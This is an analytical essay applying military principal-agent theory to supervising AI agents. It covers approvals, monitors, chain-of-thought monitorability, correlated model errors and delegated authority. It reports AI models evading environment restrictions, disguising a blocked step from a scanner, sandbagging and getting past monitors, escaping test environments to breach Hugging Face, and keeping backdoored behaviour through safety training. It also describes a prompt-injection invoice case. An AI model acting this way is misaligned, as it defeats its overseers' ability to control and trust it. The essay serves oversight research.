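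Software can also review what an AI agent has already done and pass the worrying cases to people. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, does this with its own employees' AI agents. According to AI News, its monitor read tens of millions of records of the agents' work in about five months and sent roughly 1,000 conversations to human reviewers, many of them deliberate tests. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor missed less than 0.1 percent of the traffic, but that could still be thousands of records, more than people reviewed.

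### Harmless steps that add up to harm

An approver who sees one action at a time can miss harm that results from a sequence of actions. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who allows an AI agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy detailed invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the approver knows how the file was made.

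OpenAI had a similar problem with a model it trained to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use the model got around the restrictions on its environment to publish a result it had been told to share only inside the company. In another case, an automatic scanner blocked a step, and the model disguised the step until the scanner no longer detected it. Earlier models had usually given up when they met an obstacle.

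OpenAI paused access and later restored it to a limited group with a new monitor. The monitor checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is evading a limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the record and decides whether to continue. This arrangement resembles Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything the system missed to be minor. OpenAI gave no counts, and the test was fairly easy because the company had designed the safeguards in response to failures like these. OpenAI also reported no serious evasion in the several weeks after it restored access. The first version interrupted users more than necessary, and the company has been adjusting it since.

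Monitors of this kind still miss some violations. The one that Hossain and colleagues built, which tracks where each file's contents came from, detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations. When it could block actions as well as report them, the share of attacks that did harm fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent for one AI agent.

### Watching and interrupting

As users of Claude Code gain experience, they seem to rely less on approving its actions and more on interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) in which the user interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 percent.

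Anthropic reads this as a change of method rather than a loss of interest. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical information, so interruptions only partly measure vigilance. Interrupting works best when mistakes are visible and easy to undo, as they often are in programming, and it would not help with a payment that takes a second to send.

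An AI agent can also limit itself by stopping to ask. Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Similarly, mission command requires a subordinate to report when events no longer fit the order. Stopping to ask depends on the agent recognizing its own uncertainty, and Anthropic says Claude Code may not always stop at the right moments.

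In a sample of nearly a million actions by AI agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the AI agent in the example were typical, a person who approved only irreversible actions would see one or two of its 200 requests a day, which would take little time. However, Claude classified each action in isolation, so the 0.8 percent figure would not reflect harm that builds up over several reversible steps.

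### Letting authority grow with the record

Several proposals would adjust supervision to the task and to the AI agent's record instead of fixing it in advance. The most detailed, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, would give an AI agent standing permission for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, such as operating critical infrastructure, the agent would receive permission for a single task, which would expire afterwards, and a person would approve the action where appropriate.

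An AI agent with a poor or short record would face spending limits and mandatory oversight, while one with a good record would work with little intervention. An agent would lose its permissions at once if its reputation dropped suddenly or it behaved suspiciously. If it handed part of its work to another agent, it could pass on only the permissions that part required. Other researchers have turned some of these ideas into software. *AESP* (2026), a design for AI agents that make payments, uses eight fixed checks and a queue of cases for human review.

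Tomašev and colleagues also want principals to divide a task until someone can check each piece. This makes review easier, but it would miss the harm in the invoice case, where each piece would pass and the harm comes from the combination. They recommend monitoring the process as well as the result for long or critical tasks, which would help. They offer a framework without an experiment, so how well it would work is unknown.

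A good record can also make an AI agent look safer than it is. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could build a reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. A clean record is also weaker evidence if reviewers miss harmful requests. Suppose a principal will relax supervision only when 95 percent confident that fewer than one request in 1,000 is harmful. If reviewers catch every harmful request, about 3,000 requests with none flagged as harmful would be enough, or 15 days' work at 200 a day. If they catch only 30 percent, the principal would need about 10,000, or 50 days' work. If they catch as few as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the principal would need about 22,000, or 110 days' work.

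## Where the comparison between armed forces and AI agents fails

A principal who gives an AI agent more freedom as its record grows treats it much as a president treats a general. Parts of Feaver's model still apply, because the principal hands work to something with more detailed information and loses time by watching it. But the model also assumes that the agent is a single person who has preferences and fears punishment, and all of these assumptions are doubtful for an AI agent.

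### The preference gap

Presidents can learn an officer's preferences from decades of public service. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law article that applies agency law and economics to AI, found only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own.

A gap can exist without any such interests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that nobody can write down an objective completely, so an AI agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" may close customers' complaints without resolving them. The agent also reads material that the principal never sees, such as a supplier's web page, and may act on claims the principal would have rejected.

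Some apparent shirking is incompetence, as when a customer-service AI agent misstates company policy in reply to an unfamiliar question. Civilians who distrust a general's aims watch the choices on which they have disagreed with him, but the principal of an AI agent should check most closely when instructions are vague or tasks are unfamiliar.

The company that built an AI agent may have aims that conflict with its customer's, such as using the customer's confidential data to train new models. The president knows that a general also answers to Congress, but a person using an AI agent may not know about the company's aims.

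On the other hand, a developer can measure the gap by testing an AI agent on thousands of simulated tasks, and no defense secretary could test a general in that many campaigns. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra, released that September, received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure comes from OpenAI itself.

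### Detection and written reasoning

Civilian leaders rarely see how an officer arrived at a recommendation. An AI agent, by contrast, can leave a log of every action, and many current models also write out their reasoning, which developers call the chain of thought, before they act.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for relying on it:

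1. The model needs the text for difficult reasoning, and does not do that work in internal calculations nobody can read.
2. People can read the text.
3. The text reflects the calculation that produced the answer.
4. The monitor notices harmful behavior described in it.
5. Reading it catches more than watching the actions alone.

The third condition can fail even when the text reads well. A model may reach an answer first and then write a plausible justification for it, as a staff might for a general who has already decided. The writing may also serve only to give the model more computation, or its wording may carry hidden information. No single test detects all of these problems.

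Davies and Bearman collected what the three leading American developers reported in 2026.

| Developer | What it reported |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than earlier models', and Astra can do many more tasks without writing any |
| Anthropic | Similar concerns about its most powerful models, whose ability to control what they write has risen slightly |
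| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than past models, but its reasoning remains legible and informative |

OpenAI gave the most detail. When its testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests undetected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and suggests the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security restrictions overall. It treats monitoring as a backup to training the model to behave well, and says developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

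Opinions differ on how bad the position is. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, believe their team at Google DeepMind moved researchers away from the view that written reasoning is often unfaithful. Both sides could be right if written reasoning is reliable on tasks that a model cannot do without it. In that case, the worrying part of OpenAI's report is that Astra can do more without written reasoning.

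According to press reports that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed, Astra uses a "looped" design that lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it out. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026) quotes several specialists who worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard.

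Outsiders cannot yet check much of this. Davies and Bearman judged that all three developers fully disclosed how much reading the reasoning improves a monitor, but only partly disclosed the rest. A principal should read the reasoning while it is informative, but should also keep checking actions and results.

### Punishment

An officer who considers shirking has a rank, a pension and a reputation to lose, but a failed AI agent has "no career to end," as Nichols (2026), a cyber officer in the US Air Force, writes in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*.

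Promising an AI agent a reward in its instructions is a poor substitute for a real incentive. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that an incentive must be a definite quantity that the agent observes before acting, depend on a verified result, and change what the agent can do when it decides. A larger computing budget for verified results could qualify. "You will be rewarded" meets none of these conditions, though such phrases can still shift a model's behavior.

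*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists' models of incentives may fit AI agents better than they fit people, because developers train the agents to optimize an objective. *Governing AI Agents* quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that an AI program built to care about its own resources would recreate the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.

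In Feaver's model, close monitoring deters a general because it makes punishment more likely. If penalties have no effect on an AI agent's choices, even close monitoring cannot deter a harmful act. It can only catch the act in time to stop or undo it, so a review done after a payment has gone through may be too late to recover the money.

A late discovery still helps with future tasks, because the developer can retrain the model or withdraw it. Retraining may not work, however. Nichols mentions an experiment in which Anthropic gave models hidden behavior that survived safety training. Davies and Bearman warn that penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning may lead it to hide the intention and keep the behavior. General Clark had a similar aim when he advised his officers in Bosnia to push the limits but write nothing down.

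Punishment still works on people. Nichols thinks the commander who deployed an AI agent should take the blame for its failure, so that nobody can use the agent's actions as an excuse. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that this is unlikely to be enough, because AI agents may pursue goals in ways their principals cannot predict. It proposes that the law should be able to hold AI agents themselves accountable, which would require distinct agents with stable goals.

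### Monitoring cost

Monitoring military operations mostly takes up a president's time in meetings. An AI agent acts too fast for people to keep up, no matter how many hours they spend, and in the approval experiments people's attention faded quickly. Burak Oktenli writes for the Modern War Institute that if a system acts by default, anything it finishes before a person can intervene was done without authority.

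Software, rather than people, can monitor AI agents. OpenAI now runs a monitor whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, which it says takes significant compute. But a monitor that is a second copy of the same model has the same faults as the first, a weakness that a second human staff usually lacks. Cheney learned something from his rival planning cell because its members thought differently from Schwarzkopf's planners.

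Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this with small models that bet on two-answer questions. The correlation between two copies' errors was about 0.7, where 0 would mean unrelated mistakes and 1 identical ones. If ρ is that correlation, N copies are worth

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten copies are therefore worth 10 ÷ 7.3, or about 1.4, and no number of copies can be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.7, which is also about 1.4. The ten together were right 67.6 percent of the time and one alone 70.2 percent, so the other nine added nothing. Mixing models from different developers lowered the correlation to 0.4, which makes ten worth about 2.2.

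Larger models doing harder work may behave differently, perhaps in ways a principal would not like. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also make similar mistakes, especially larger models and models from the same company. A monitor from another developer is probably better than a copy of the AI agent, but it may still miss what the agent missed, just as successive reviewers of the Belgrade embassy target missed the same error because they relied on the same databases.

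Because copies of a model share faults, a principal can also detect some of them with less monitoring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the copies do 10,000 tasks a month and a fault appears in one task in 1,000, or ten times a month. A light check with a 20 percent chance of catching each case will miss all ten in about 11 percent of months (0.8¹⁰). In the other 89 percent, the principal learns of the fault within the month, and the developer can then try to fix it in every copy, whereas dismissing one general doesn't correct the others. But the arithmetic assumes that the check misses cases at random, and a check that can't detect this kind of fault will miss all ten.

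### Operational cost

Close control can make people resentful, as Falk and Kosfeld found in the laboratory, and discourage a staff from thinking. There is no obvious reason for either to happen with an AI agent. It will not resign, and having one proposal refused need not stop it from making an unusual one later. Models learn from human writing, so they could conceivably imitate resentment, but a principal has little reason to plan for it.

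Close control still causes delay, which can take up a larger share of an AI agent's task than of a person's. Suppose a task needs ten approvals and each takes 15 minutes to arrive. An employee who needs eight hours for the work finishes in ten and a half, about 1.3 times as long. An AI agent that needs 20 minutes finishes in 170, or 8.5 times as long. Strict limits set beforehand add no time during the task, so they are a much more practical way for the principal to control an AI agent closely than requirements that make it wait.

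### Selection, shared purpose and honest reporting

Mission command needs competent people, mutual trust and shared understanding, according to Army doctrine quoted in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*. Armies get these partly by promoting officers slowly. An AI model released last month has had no career, and a new version may replace it before it has much of a record.

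Testing can fill part of this gap, but only if the principal tests the agent on the actual work. An officer who can plan a campaign can probably read a map, but an AI agent that succeeds at a hard task may fail an easy one. Nichols reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours in all six attempts, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. He wants units to certify AI agents for each task and retest them whenever someone alters the model.

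AI agents can partly share their principals' purpose. The law expects a human agent to interpret instructions in light of what the principal wants, and sometimes to ask. *Governing AI Agents* suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, which should make them ask more often. Nichols says that he has taught himself to give AI agents a commander's intent and that they can act on it. His evidence comes from a hobby project in which several dozen AI agents in his basement look for underpriced computer hardware, and he admits that he is his only auditor.

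Honest reporting is the hardest to establish with AI agents. A human agent must tell the principal material facts, but it is often unclear what an AI agent "knows" and whether it reports that accurately. In the model in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, an AI agent that earns a bonus for unverified success always reports success. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after escaping their testing environments. Stated limits therefore need a check that the AI agent does not control, and principals need records that it cannot edit.

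### Who wants closer supervision, and who wants looser

Oktenli argues for tighter control over AI agents than a commander would normally place on an officer, because an enemy can persuade a model to drop its restraint. In a cyberattack on roughly thirty organizations disclosed in November 2025, the attackers convinced a model that it was running an authorized defensive exercise. Oktenli wants a mechanism outside the model to enforce permission. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a fixed time and cancel the action unless the required authorization arrived. It could still collect sensor data or reposition itself without authorization.

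*The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from INSS at the National Defense University, calls autonomous AI agents "fundamentally inappropriate" as "primary drivers" of military command. Human commanders can slow a fight down, but AI systems built for speed, facing an enemy's AI systems, might escalate before anyone understands what is happening.

Nichols holds the opposite view, at least for intelligence and cyber work. He would give a unit of AI agents a mission and a commander's intent and let it keep working when communications fail, as a good subordinate would. *Governing AI Agents* supports part of his case from outside the military, arguing that relying heavily on human oversight undermines the reason for using AI agents.

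These positions are closer than they sound, because Nichols also uses tool limits and kill switches and would not yet let his units use lethal force. The main disagreement is over what a system should do when the commander is out of reach and the next action is consequential but short of lethal force. Oktenli's system would stop, while Nichols's would carry on. Stopping is safer if the AI agent has misunderstood or an enemy has deceived it, but an enemy who knows the rule can halt the operation by jamming the agent's link to the commander.

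*Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes keeping human authority through limits that apply continuously and adjust to conditions, rather than through occasional intervention. Such limits would keep working during a communications failure, though someone has to choose good limits beforehand.
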